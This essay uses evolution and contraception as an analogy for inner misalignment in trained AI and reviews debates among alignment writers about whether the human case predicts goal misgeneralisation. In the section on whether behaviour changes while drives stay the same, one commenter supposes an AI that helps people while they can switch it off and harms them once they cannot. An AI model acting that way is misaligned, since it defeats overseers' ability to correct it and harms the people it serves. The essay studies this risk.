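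An animal's body cannot detect whether it has conceived until days or weeks later, long after any trace of the act has faded. This makes it hard to take away the bonus only when the animal has not conceived. So the delay can explain both why the pleasure comes with the act and why it does not depend on whether the animal conceives.

### People who plan ahead

The explanation is convincing for an animal that learns only from rewards. Most people, however, learn that sex leads to children from being told, rather than from having sex and seeing what happens. They can then plan for a child without their brains having to keep a trace of the act for nine months, just as someone can plant a walnut tree for nuts that will take years to appear.

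People work toward goals much more than nine months away when they save for a pension, train as surgeons or build cathedrals. Thinking about a distant goal can also give some of the pleasure now. Imagining a baby asleep on one's shoulder, for example, may be pleasant enough to compete with other immediate pleasures. Evolution would still have to make the brain enjoy the right thoughts, which is again the problem of connecting genes to ideas.

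Contraception itself requires foresight. A woman who gets an implant has a minor procedure today to avoid a pregnancy that might otherwise occur in two years. If she ignored everything nine months or more away, she would have no reason to get one. Her decision shows that she cares a good deal about whether she has a child in the future, and that at present she does not want one.

Ainslie's account of addiction helps to distinguish protected sex from impatience. He argues that the brain rewards addictions in the same way as other choices, so they differ only in their time course. An addictive reward produces a temporary preference, which is strong when the drug is near and weaker when it is further away. By this test, protected sex is usually an ordinary goal, because couples often decide on it weeks in advance and are still content with the decision the next day.

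Ainslie himself uses birth control as an example of how rewards can diverge from fitness. Natural selection built the reward system, but it works so slowly that people have to be guided by the rewards themselves. He calls the connection between these rewards and adaptiveness "purely historic". Birth control can make people better off by their own standards and still reduce the number of their descendants. His explanation depends on selection taking generations to correct the reward system, so it would apply equally if babies were born the morning after sex.

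Natural selection can also adjust discounting. In *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan*, Lu and Wang derive a person's discount rate from the chance of dying, the decline of fertility with age, and the care children need. In their simulations, people who invest more in their children discount the future less, and discounting falls early in life and rises again later. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* also concludes that the rate is probably U-shaped across life, whereas Rogers expected young adults to be the most impatient.

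Lu and Wang compared their prediction about parental care with data from 22 cultures. In cultures where parents reported a stronger motivation to care for their children, people were more willing to wait a month for a larger sum of money. The correlation between parental motivation and discounting was −0.44. After adjustment for national income, it was −0.41 and no longer significant by the usual standard. The data are too limited to show that caring for children makes people patient. But if selection can adjust patience even roughly as these models suppose, it could have made a species more patient about events nine months away when the species needed to care about them, rather than having to work around a fixed discount rate.

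Finally, a discount rate determines how much weight a goal gets, but not which goals a person has. Two people might both discount at 2% a year, while one wants as many descendants as possible and the other wants two children and a quiet house. Making them both more patient would not make their goals more alike. The same is true of trained agents, whose training reward is often discounted too. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 as much as an immediate one. An agent that neglects it is doing what its training favoured, and its learned objective could match the training reward perfectly.

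### The lamp and the button

A delay can even make the right goal easier to identify. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case where a lamp comes on ten seconds after an agent presses a button. The timing of the reward indicates that the goal is the lamp rather than the button press. If the lamp came on instantly, the timing would not distinguish the two.

A learning rule that keeps track of time could use the clue. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, temporal-difference learning would assign about 35% of the reward's value to the button press and nearly all of it to the moment just before the light. But a process that only compares the total reward agents earn cannot use the clue, because agents that value the light earn the same total as agents that value pressing the button.

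Natural selection is in this position with sex and children. The nine-month gap makes it clear to any biologist that fitness depends on the birth and not on the act. But suppose some of our ancestors wanted children and others wanted only sex, and both groups had sex equally often and cared for their babies equally well. They would have left the same number of descendants however long pregnancy lasted. Selection could have favored one group over the other only if there had been a kind of sex that could not lead to children, the equivalent of a button with no lamp attached.

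## Fourth explanation: sex and reproduction were not separated until recently

As long as sex regularly led to children, ancestors who wanted sex and loved the babies that followed could have behaved just like ancestors who wanted descendants. If they did, natural selection could not have favored either group over the other.

This is a case of unidentifiability, where several goals fit the training situations equally well, so those situations don't determine which one the system learns. The CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the far right had the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues expect most learned optimisers that score well to have an objective other than the training reward, because many other objectives may fit the same training situations. Counting objectives does not prove this, since training may favour some far more strongly than others, but it does show that good behaviour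 in training is weak evidence of the right goal.

A reader of the essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* uses fur to illustrate the problem. In a cold place, selection favours long fur, but it equally favours the rule "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm". Wanting fitness itself would amount to a gigantic set of such rules, with the right response to every possible environment. Unused rules tend to decay, because mutations that damage them do no harm. The rule "if there is reliable contraception, want children directly" would have been unused for nearly all of human history.

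### Older ways of avoiding children

The argument assumes that our ancestors could rarely have sex without risking a child. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, an alternative title for the same essay, criticises the common story that contraception separated sex from reproduction only recently. People had other ways to avoid pregnancy long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. In Genesis, Onan withdraws during sex so as not to give his dead brother's wife a child. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and historians attribute much of the decline to withdrawal and abstinence.

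Some of these older practices hardly bear on the argument. People who abstain avoid births only by giving up sex, as Yoruba mothers in Nigeria traditionally did for two years or more after a birth. Prolonged nursing does allow sex with a lower chance of conception, because frequent suckling suppresses ovulation. San mothers in the Kalahari nursed for years and had children about four years apart. But a baby who comes too soon can endanger the older child, so a woman who wanted as many surviving descendants as possible might have spaced her births in the same way.

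Infanticide separated sex from parenthood much more completely. Parents in many societies have killed or abandoned newborns, often when a baby was sickly or arrived too soon after the last one. Someone who enjoyed sex but cared nothing for babies could have abandoned all of their own and left no descendants. Selection could therefore act strongly on how people felt about a baby after it was born, and most people do come to love their babies. This fits the fourth explanation well, since the separate desire that evolved for the stage after birth, when our ancestors had a real choice, is stronger than the one for the stage when they had little choice.

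Withdrawal complicates this explanation because it allows sex without a child, though unreliably. Nobody knows how many births it prevented in prehistory, and the number matters because selection can act on small differences given enough time. Suppose a genetic variant made people want children directly and so gave its carriers 5% more surviving children than other people. By the replicator equation, it would spread from 1% of the population to 99% in about 184 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. With a 0.1% advantage, this would take more than 250,000 years, close to the whole history of our species.

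So people who wanted only sex must have done almost exactly as well as people who wanted descendants, or else the variants needed for selection must have been missing. The calculation assumes that a suitable variant existed, but the difficulty of connecting genes to ideas gives some reason to doubt that. The premise is probably close to true for most of prehistory, but it may not be a sufficient explanation without the second one.

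### Whether the new environment explains the whole gap

Nate Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022) that people do not pursue genetic fitness and regularly sacrifice it for other things they value. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that people are fitness maximisers whose environment has changed too fast. She wrote that the sex drive was an excellent proxy for offspring until birth control. She thinks humans were much better adapted to pursue fitness before the Industrial Revolution, and especially before farming, and that evolution is now "retraining" them. On this view, the change of environment fully explains why people now fall short of maximising fitness, and nothing else went wrong in how they got their goals.

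Tekofsky also knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their children. Another reader replied that Tekofsky herself calls these people a small minority, so most people today are not like that. Ben Pace pointed out that modern medicine lets a woman have her eggs removed and pay or persuade other women to bear the children. He guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands. Tekofsky replied that anyone who tried it would face condemnation and perhaps legal trouble, and that the children might suffer too. Her reply is fair for surrogacy on that scale, but it does little to explain why so few men are eager to donate sperm.

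Rob Bensinger suggested a sharper test. Parents who cared about fitness itself should be strongly tempted to have many poor children with few options if that produced more descendants, but most would find the idea repellent. Tekofsky thought that parents might overestimate how much wealth helps their children to reproduce, which would still make them optimisers, though bad ones. But a mistaken belief would not explain the revulsion, which suggests that parents care about their children's happiness for its own sake. Tekofsky later withdrew her longer defence, now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, and said that she and Soares had probably meant different things by "optimizer".

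Quintin Pope made an equally strong claim on different grounds, writing that details specific to evolution "entirely explain" the gap. One such detail was that ancestral humans had no concept of fitness. James Payor objected that our ancestors could think about the multitude of their descendants or the power of their family. Pope agreed that they had related ideas, and added that people are more likely to value those than fitness itself. In Pope's version, the gap came from something missing in the ancestral environment, and contraception only made the gap visible.

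It helps to ask separately why people came to want sex for its own sake and why this desire now leads away from fitness. The change of environment answers the second question well. University of Michigan's *Contraception, evolution and the genetic maintenance of same-sex sexual behavior* (2023) describes an analysis by Song and Zhang of more than 300,000 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a health and genetics database. Heterosexuals with more sexual partners used to have more children, but since the 1960s they have had fewer. This is what one would expect to see when a proxy stops being correlated with fitness, although number of partners is not the same as amount of sex, and much besides the arrival of the pill changed in that decade.

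The first question is harder for this explanation. In the red-door maze, the agent that seeks red things has the wrong goal before anyone builds a blue door, and the new maze only reveals it. Similarly, people desired sex before contraception existed. Unidentifiability explains why selection did not replace that desire with a desire for descendants, but it doesn't explain why selection produced a desire for sex rather than a desire for descendants in the first place. The earlier explanations offer possible reasons: pursuing sex requires less computation than pursuing fitness, sex involves nerves that genes can target, and its reward is immediate.

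Tekofsky's claim is therefore too strong. People who wanted descendants above all could have used the same contraceptives only to time their births. The gap in births required both the new environment and an existing desire for something other than descendants.

### Selection after contraception

Tekofsky predicted that in a few generations everyone alive will descend from people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive. Her prediction depends on heritability, the share of the differences in a trait among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. If genes don't influence how many children people have, parents of large families can't pass on a genetic tendency to have them.

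Collins and Page (2018) review the evidence in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before birth rates began to fall, and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. Most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. We would expect such a rise under unidentifiability, since genetic differences in how much people want children would have had little effect on births until people could control them. Another reason for the low early figure, according to Collins and Page, is that selection had probably already removed the variants that reduced fertility in the old conditions.

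They also cite evidence against the idea that having a small family improves long-term fitness. One study found that people's number of grandchildren rises almost linearly with their number of children, and another found that the same genetic influences affect both. A study of a modern post-industrial society is titled *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012). Parents of two may well give their children a better start, but on this evidence they still end up with fewer descendants than parents who have more children.

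To forecast birth rates, Collins and Page take the United Nations' model and change what happens in countries where birth rates have already fallen. Every five years, average fertility f changes by

Δf = (h²/g) · (θ − f)

Here h² is the heritability, which they set at 0.3, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, which they set at 6. θ is the number of children in the average child's family. It is larger than f because big families contribute more children. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average woman has two, but every child comes from a family with four children.

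Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, and under that assumption θ is always exactly f + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3/6 = 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever its current level. Their median forecasts for the end of the century are:

| | UN-style model | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Births per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
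| Births per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Much of this result therefore comes from the model's assumptions. Apart from random variation, the model does not allow birth rates to keep falling in a country that has completed the transition to small families, yet rates have often done so. *Fertility is going to go up* (Collins, 2013) had already suggested that a recent rise in developed countries was the beginning of a broad recovery, but rates in most rich countries have fallen since. Collins and Page acknowledge that their forecast assumes no new shocks, and mention possible ones, including virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time with each other.

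*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) presents a model that includes culture. It separates an inherited preference for a large or small family from the way of life a person adopts, as Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. At the start, 80% of the population would prefer a small family, but nobody has shown them how to live that way, so birth rates stay high. Once a few people adopt the new way of life, it spreads quickly and births fall. The people who prefer large families then have more children, and in the first version of the model they eventually take over. In the second version, low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families.

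The hidden 80% are an assumption, but they illustrate the fourth explanation. For generations, people with opposite preferences have the same number of children, so selection favors neither preference. Once a single new option becomes available, they start to have different numbers of children.

Inherited preferences may still fail to raise birth rates in the long run. Suppose women from a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, but one in five of these daughters grows up to want a small family. Each mother then has 0.96 daughters who follow her example, and the group shrinks unless others join it. High-fertility groups are also changing. In 46 of 48 surveyed countries, most of them developing, younger generations of women had fewer children by age 30 than older ones. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, a study of France, reports that the influence of the family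 a woman grew up in was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s.

There is fairly good evidence that selection now favours some heritable traits that lead to more births, but it is uncertain when, or whether, this will show in birth rates. It is also unclear which traits selection favours. Collins and Page take no position, but mention a preference for children, personality and the ability to attract a partner as possibilities. A person may have four children because they wanted four or because they often forgot to take the pill. Selection favours the traits behind both outcomes equally, so even a full recovery in birth rates would not show that people had come to want descendants.

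### Trying to align humans with fitness

In one thought experiment, a god wants humans to value genetic fitness for its own sake. The god has unlimited power but is only as clever as people today. It can kill people, clone them and reorganise their societies, but it does not know how to rewire a brain.

The god might begin by punishing people who pursue sex without reproduction. Contraception already carries a genetic penalty, but the god could increase it, for instance by making anyone who uses a condom permanently infertile. After enough generations, people would probably dislike condoms. But they could still enjoy other kinds of sex that cannot lead to a child, and they wouldn't necessarily want descendants any more than before.

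In a more elaborate plan, the god asks couples, just before sex, whether it will produce a child. It clones some of those who answer correctly and kills some of those who do not. (It then undoes the conversation by time travel so that people don't give up sex out of fear.) Once people have an inborn sense of which acts will lead to a birth, the god selects those who have sex only when they sense that it will produce a child. This would link sex to births far more closely than evolution did, but it would probably produce people who love reproductive sex, find other sex distasteful, and still have no interest in a sperm bank.

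Hubinger and colleagues state that adding situations succeeds only if, for every objective that training reaches more easily than the intended one, the two disagree in some situation and training favours the intended one there. If objectives with shorter descriptions are easier to reach, the number of possible rivals doubles with each bit added to the intended objective's description. A 20-bit objective has about a million shorter rivals. One situation can eliminate many of them, as randomly placing the coin did in CoinRun, but fitness is complicated and has many simple correlates.

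So if our ancestors had had reliable contraception for 10,000 generations, the gap in births would probably be much smaller today. People might crave babies, find protected sex dull or be bad at planning ahead, and any one of these traits would have been enough to narrow the gap. To make people want fitness itself, the god would also need situations in which fitness diverged from loving babies, from having many children of one's own, and from any other goal that usually led to it.

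The god could instead use culture to raise everyone to believe that spreading one's genes is the purpose of life. People adopt stranger beliefs from those around them. The god could test who really holds this belief by moving some people to a society that despises it and seeing who keeps it. But beliefs drift over generations, and the children of sincere believers may not share their parents' belief. The god might therefore make devotion to fitness extremely attractive to potential partners for hundreds of generations, hoping that people evolve to learn the idea readily and care about it.

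People who only feigned the desire could pass this test. A man who praised large families but secretly had a vasectomy might fool a human judge, but he would fail under natural selection, which depends on how many descendants he leaves. But a man who had ten children purely to be admired would do as well as one who sincerely wanted them. He need not be scheming, as a deceptively aligned system would be. As long as large families bring admiration, his desire for status leads to the same acts as the other man's desire for descendants. To tell the two men apart, the god would have to stop rewarding large families with admiration and see which man kept having children.

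## Whether the human case is evidence about trained AI

Writers on AI risk usually get from the human case to AI by an argument with three premises:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that matter here.

People who argue from the human case conclude that a trained AI will not pursue what its developers trained it for. Critics have attacked all three premises of this argument, and how much their objections matter depends on how strong a conclusion the argument is meant to support.

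At a minimum, the human case is an existence proof that optimising for one thing can produce a creature that wants something else. It can also illustrate a mechanism, in which a drive spreads because of its effects in one environment and persists in another where it no longer has those effects. The most ambitious use treats the human case as evidence that a gap between an AI's training reward and what it wants is likely, and perhaps large. Hubinger and colleagues were cautious, calling the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, "to some extent, an existence proof", and they based their case about AI on separate arguments.

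### Did selection optimise humans for fitness?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, thinks the first premise is mistaken because fitness is a measurement of selection, not its target. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. One gene has a light and a dark version, and 100 moths carry 120 copies of the light version and 80 of the dark. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones, and every moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene. The next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. Each original light copy has left 45 copies on average and each dark copy 32.5, which are the fitnesses of the two versions. But the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitnesses only measure how strong that selection was.

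When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths were better hidden from birds and became common. When the air cleared, light moths became common again. Sotala concludes that selection favours different traits at different times and has no single target. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. For example, a bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and gets more water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other, put energy into wood and produce less fruit.

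Sotala draws a hopeful conclusion from this. Selection favoured people who cared about their offspring, and most people still do. Unlike evolution, developers who train an AI to classify pictures keep the selection criterion constant, so the AI should be even more likely to keep doing what they selected it for. Sotala considers this weak evidence and is wary of arguing from analogy at all.

A commenter on his essay accepts most of the biology but says that cause and effect run differently in the two cases. A breeder chooses a colour and arranges the moths' lives to favour it. In nature, moths become darker or lighter because that colour helps them survive and reproduce, so it is more accurate to say that selection favours survival and reproduction than that it favours either colour. The commenter adds that the criteria can shift in AI training too. A program that learns Go by playing other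 versions of itself may win with some tactic at first, then stop earning reward for it once its opponents learn to defend against it.

Sotala answered that the Go program is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin and later favour bacteria that don't. His objection still fails, because selection always favours bacteria that leave more descendants than their rivals, just as training always rewards the program for winning.

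Inner misalignment requires only that a drive spread because of some effect that later disappeared, not that selection had a single fixed target. Sotala agrees with this modest version. He rejects a stronger one, which he finds in many statements of the argument, that people now behave in ways completely divorced from what selection favoured and that AI will depart from its training just as drastically. His objection therefore weakens the human case as a basis for estimating how likely misalignment is, but not as an existence proof or an illustration. Even against the estimate, the objection is limited, because developers train language models in several stages with different objectives and so do not keep the criterion constant either.

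*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from about January 2026, raises the simpler objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals. A reply to the essay argues that this makes no difference, because gradient descent has no goals either. The people who start a training run are like an alien who put the first self-copying molecule on Earth. Selection would have worked the same way whatever the alien hoped for.

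### Do humans fail by the standard of fitness?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are a great success for natural selection, measured by the number of copies of their genes. He puts the human score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. The "sharp left turn" is a feared scenario in which an AI's abilities leap forward and its alignment fails to keep up. Cannell thinks humans went through such a leap and their score rose sharply. He dismisses condom use as a minor detail of evolution's design, and believes that a human who thought only about fitness would probably have been a worse design. Some people do consciously seek descendants, such as the old nobility who cared about bloodlines, and he expects their genes would spread if the other drives failed too often.

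Cannell also argues that if intelligence regularly stopped species from reproducing, we should find ruins left by clever dinosaurs or elephants that died out, and we find none. But we would also find none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build anything, so the lack of ruins is weak evidence about how often intelligence has this effect.

His critics replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the total number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than other people, but each copy in a population of 100 lowers everyone's offspring by 0.2% of the original number. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. When all 100 people carry it, the reductions add up to 20%, so each person has 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, and the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite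 effects would disappear, even though it would make the population grow.

Another reader objected that by this standard a gene could score perfectly while reducing a species from a million members to ten. Cannell pointed out that groups and species compete as well as genes. The critics agreed, but thought that most selection, by far, happens within a population. They added that anyone who decides what a search was for by looking at the extreme result it produced will never find a case of misalignment.

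Cannell says that humans are a success by any reasonable measure, so he thinks the choice of measure does not matter. He may be right about that, but the second premise concerns what people want. The human population grew largely because farming, sanitation and medicine kept more people alive, none of which required anyone to want more descendants. His argument is more relevant to the step from a gap to a disaster. A species can want many things besides fitness and still remain very fit for a long time, so the human case does not show that a gap has to end badly.

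In his 2022 essay, Nate Soares tests what people want by imagining offers that anyone who cared only about fitness would accept. In one, a surgeon removes your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery and installs a module that finds safe places with plenty of food by reasoning. If the loss would make you less attractive to partners, the surgeon compensates for that too. In another, you die, and something made from your atoms spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. This would be about the best offer possible for a fitness maximiser, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares also doubts that parents would stop loving children who moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

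He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would probably have produced such a change already. He also accepts that many people care a lot about having children, though people can do so without maximising fitness. More controversially, he claims that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He expects small differences between an AI's goals and ours to grow once the AI has far more options. The offers support his claim about people, but they aren't evidence of how an AI's goals would develop.

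Sotala takes a different approach to the second premise and asks whether anything has gone wrong at all. People have always wanted to look after children as well as to have sex, and they limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births had ended in infanticide. Foragers, whose children are a burden well into their teens, tend to have fewer children than farmers, whose children soon start to work. Sotala infers that people inherited a way of weighing children against everything else, which still works as it always has. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to forager-like habits, which would make small families unsurprising.

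One critic objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and demanding pregnancy. The critic said this is why contraceptives have such large effects wherever they become available. The critic also mentioned that some sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children, while other men aren't interested in donating.

Sotala answered that men don't want to donate to sperm banks simply because there were none in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured using them. But this explanation supports the second premise. If men had wanted fitness itself, they would not have needed a separate desire to donate.

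The two sides also disagree about how much people's behaviour can change in a new environment while their drives stay the same. The reply under Sotala's essay argues that a drive to breathe hardly differs from the act of breathing, but people have to work out how to act on curiosity, altruism and the fear of death. For most of history, nobody could set out to eradicate a disease. Then people learned to manufacture vaccines, set up international organisations and wiped out smallpox, all without any new drive. An AI with an abstract goal might change its behaviour just as suddenly. For example, it might help people as long as they could switch it off and harm them once they couldn't.

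Sotala finds the same example reassuring. Ancient people would not have understood the vaccine, but they also hated disease and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. If an AI's goals carried over to new situations this well, we would probably be happy with the result. However, ancient people would recognise the motive because they shared our drives. An AI's drives could carry over just as well and still alarm us if they were never the ones its developers wanted.

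### Does AI training resemble evolution?

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the most detailed case against the third premise. Pope points out that selection shapes reward circuits and a way of learning, and each brain then learns by itself. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, after which selection makes one small adjustment to the population's genes. Selection doesn't correct someone who is learning the wrong thing during those years. In AI training, the algorithm adjusts the network itself at every step, using data and rewards that the developers have chosen.

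Pope argues that developers would repeat evolution's failure only if they built a learner whose inner rewards did not refer to what the developers wanted, gave it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that supervises it, and let it run without interference. He compares evolution to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other carmakers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from these explosions.

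Pope also rejects the comparison between modern people and the CoinRun agents, which researchers trained on one kind of level and tested on another. Each modern person learns from birth in modern surroundings, rather than growing up in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one. He therefore sees ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data.

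This argument is convincing for learned desires but less so for innate reward. The circuits that make sex pleasant evolved before modern contraceptives, and growing up where contraceptives are available does not rebuild them. These circuits do operate in a different environment from the one that shaped them.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution had a much harder task than AI training does. Evolution produces a genome, which has to specify a creature that will want the right thing as an adult, whatever its surroundings. The equivalent for AI would be to choose only a network's architecture and the settings of its learning algorithm, and hope that the right goals followed. Nobody is trying to do that, so evolution's failure is very weak evidence about what training can do.

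Pope prefers to compare AI training with how a person learns within a single lifetime. In that comparison, a person's innate rewards correspond to the training reward, and the person's values correspond to the AI's learned objective. He thinks this comparison is much more informative than the one with evolution, but still not very informative.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, accepts much the same comparison but says that it too shows a gap between values and reward. He compares evolution to the whole field of machine learning research, and learning within a lifetime to the training of one system. People's values differ from what would bring them the most reward in future, as when a monk gives up sex he would enjoy, and also from what would maximise their fitness. Kokotajlo therefore expects two gaps in AI, one between a system's values and what scores best in training, and another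 between its values and what its makers intended.

Someone replied that the second gap should be much smaller for AI, because developers can specify their goals in detail and give frequent feedback, while evolution's feedback was very sparse. Kokotajlo was not sure the difference was so large. He compared about 50 years for fitness, roughly the time it takes to have grandchildren, with about five months for training an AI, a ratio of 120. He added that an AI reads and thinks so fast that it might do more thinking in those months than a person does in 50 years. The counterargument was that selection needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait, which makes the ratio 10,000 or more. Kokotajlo wanted somebody to model and measure the effect. Without that work, neither ratio is enough to tell how large the gap will be.

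Another argument uses the comparison as grounds for optimism. The goals that evolution gave people, such as food, sex, love and revenge, bring frequent feedback during life. People learn to pursue these goals fairly reliably, which suggests that developers can also instil goals if they pick ones that are easy to learn. An objector described this as lowering your aim until you find an easy enough target. Evolution also worked through billions of lives, with little risk that any one of them would cause a global catastrophe. And some people care intensely about the distant future, which gives them no feedback.

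Some recent training methods look more like evolution than Pope's description suggests. Developers often train one network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train another. One participant in these debates noted that the first network plays a role like that of innate reward circuits. Language models also now write long chains of reasoning before answering hard problems. A reader asked whether this was the kind of two-level process Pope had described, with a lot of inner work for each outer correction. One answer was that a language model does not start from random settings, because it already contains a representation of human values. A chain of even 100,000 words would also have far fewer steps than the billion updates in Pope's estimate.

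None of this affects the existence proof, since a process optimised people for one thing and they ended up wanting others. Pope's argument does make the human case weaker evidence about how likely this is in AI, because much of the human gap may come from features that AI training lacks. It also means that contraception shows only how fixed innate rewards behave in a new environment, which is not quite the same as how a trained network behaves in one.

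### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" returns to Yudkowsky's example of ice cream and adds sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Nobody watching our ancestors could easily have predicted that people would invent ice cream or sucralose. Lawfare's review connects the comparison with the book's prediction that companies will struggle to steer a superintelligence's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the link between an AI's training and its goals would be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

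Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that the authors' organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the public was tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. Other reviewers wanted more argument. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as "barely justified" the claim that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however developers train them. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally that the book does not fully explain some of its premises.

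The philosopher William MacAskill thought the analogy was fine for giving the public the gist of how training works, and for showing that you don't automatically get what you trained for in unfamiliar situations. But he thought it was a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. No one was steering evolution to produce creatures that would maximise fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it fail, and adjust it in much finer detail than selection can adjust a brain. They can also look inside the network, at least partly, and train away any general desire for power.

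The ice cream example shows why testing matters. Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise a desire for it. Developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they don't want. But they can do this only for behaviour they have seen or thought of, and the example worries Yudkowsky and Soares because nobody would have thought of ice cream.

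A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had overstated how much its argument relies on the analogy. On this reading, evolution and some examples from AI show only that the link between training and goals is complicated. The book then adds that some complications are hard to find or fix, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built further AIs. It does say that its conclusion would be different if all the complications were visible early and easy to solve. Another participant doubted that many readers would read the argument this way. If the defender is right, the book relies much less on the human case, but its conclusion then depends on claims about finding and fixing faults in AI, and the evidence for those claims has to come mostly from AI.

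### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano had suggested animal breeding as a better analogy, because breeders, like developers, can deliberately shape the result. He wrote that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. A critic of the book complained that neither its chapter on training nor the supporting material online contained an answer to this argument.

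*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs as its example. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong response of the bonding hormone oxytocin to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the main exceptions were bred for aggression. Training has further advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a chosen direction. Developers also choose what to reward, whereas parents cannot switch off the rewards that a child's brain can give for lying, cheating and bullying.

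The essay does not treat dogs as conclusive evidence, since a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with owners who loved dogs more and played with them all day. It also notes that gradient descent can change an AI's personality suddenly and broadly, in ways people's personalities do not usually change, and it recommends studying AI systems directly instead of arguing about which analogy is best.

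A MIRI staff member gave a personal answer to Christiano's argument, which neither author of the book had commented on. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey see orange poorly, so there was little selection against the colour. Developers may likewise be unable to see some aspects of an AI's behaviour, and training would leave those aspects free to vary. Even breeders who know their animals well get surprises, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. The staff member also argued that a great many different systems could pass any given set of tests, most of them unlike what the developers had in mind.

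The critic still objected that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If so, the outcome depends mainly on whether the simplest solution that fits the training data is the one the developers want, and the number of complicated solutions that also fit matters little. The MIRI employee accepted that the tendency exists but did not think it strong enough to remove the problem. Both agreed that developers do not yet know how to choose the right data.

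A different objection is that developers cannot easily test how an AI would behave with much more power. Watching a dog with strangers does not show a breeder how it would behave if it had great power. An AI that moved from answering questions to running its own factories would have far more ways to get what it wanted. Giving it power gradually would not reproduce the final situation, and a clever system might not believe that a staged version was real. Contraception is still a good example here, because people used technology to satisfy old desires in ways that had not been tested in any earlier environment.

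### Estimating the likelihood

In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker predicts that history will repeat itself and the first human-level AI will have goals that bear no resemblance to its training objective. The other, Simplicia, replies that experience flatly contradicts this, because people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Her point is evidence against the idea that optimisation has no predictable effect on behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because the CoinRun agents were also good at their task until the researchers moved the coin.

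*The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses an example from war to argue that the human case should now carry little weight as evidence about trained AI. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next one. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine from that statistic, because even poor direct evidence about that war is much better. Similarly, evolution might have been a sensible place to start in 2005, when nobody had trained anything like today's AI, but researchers can now directly study how AI systems behave outside their training.

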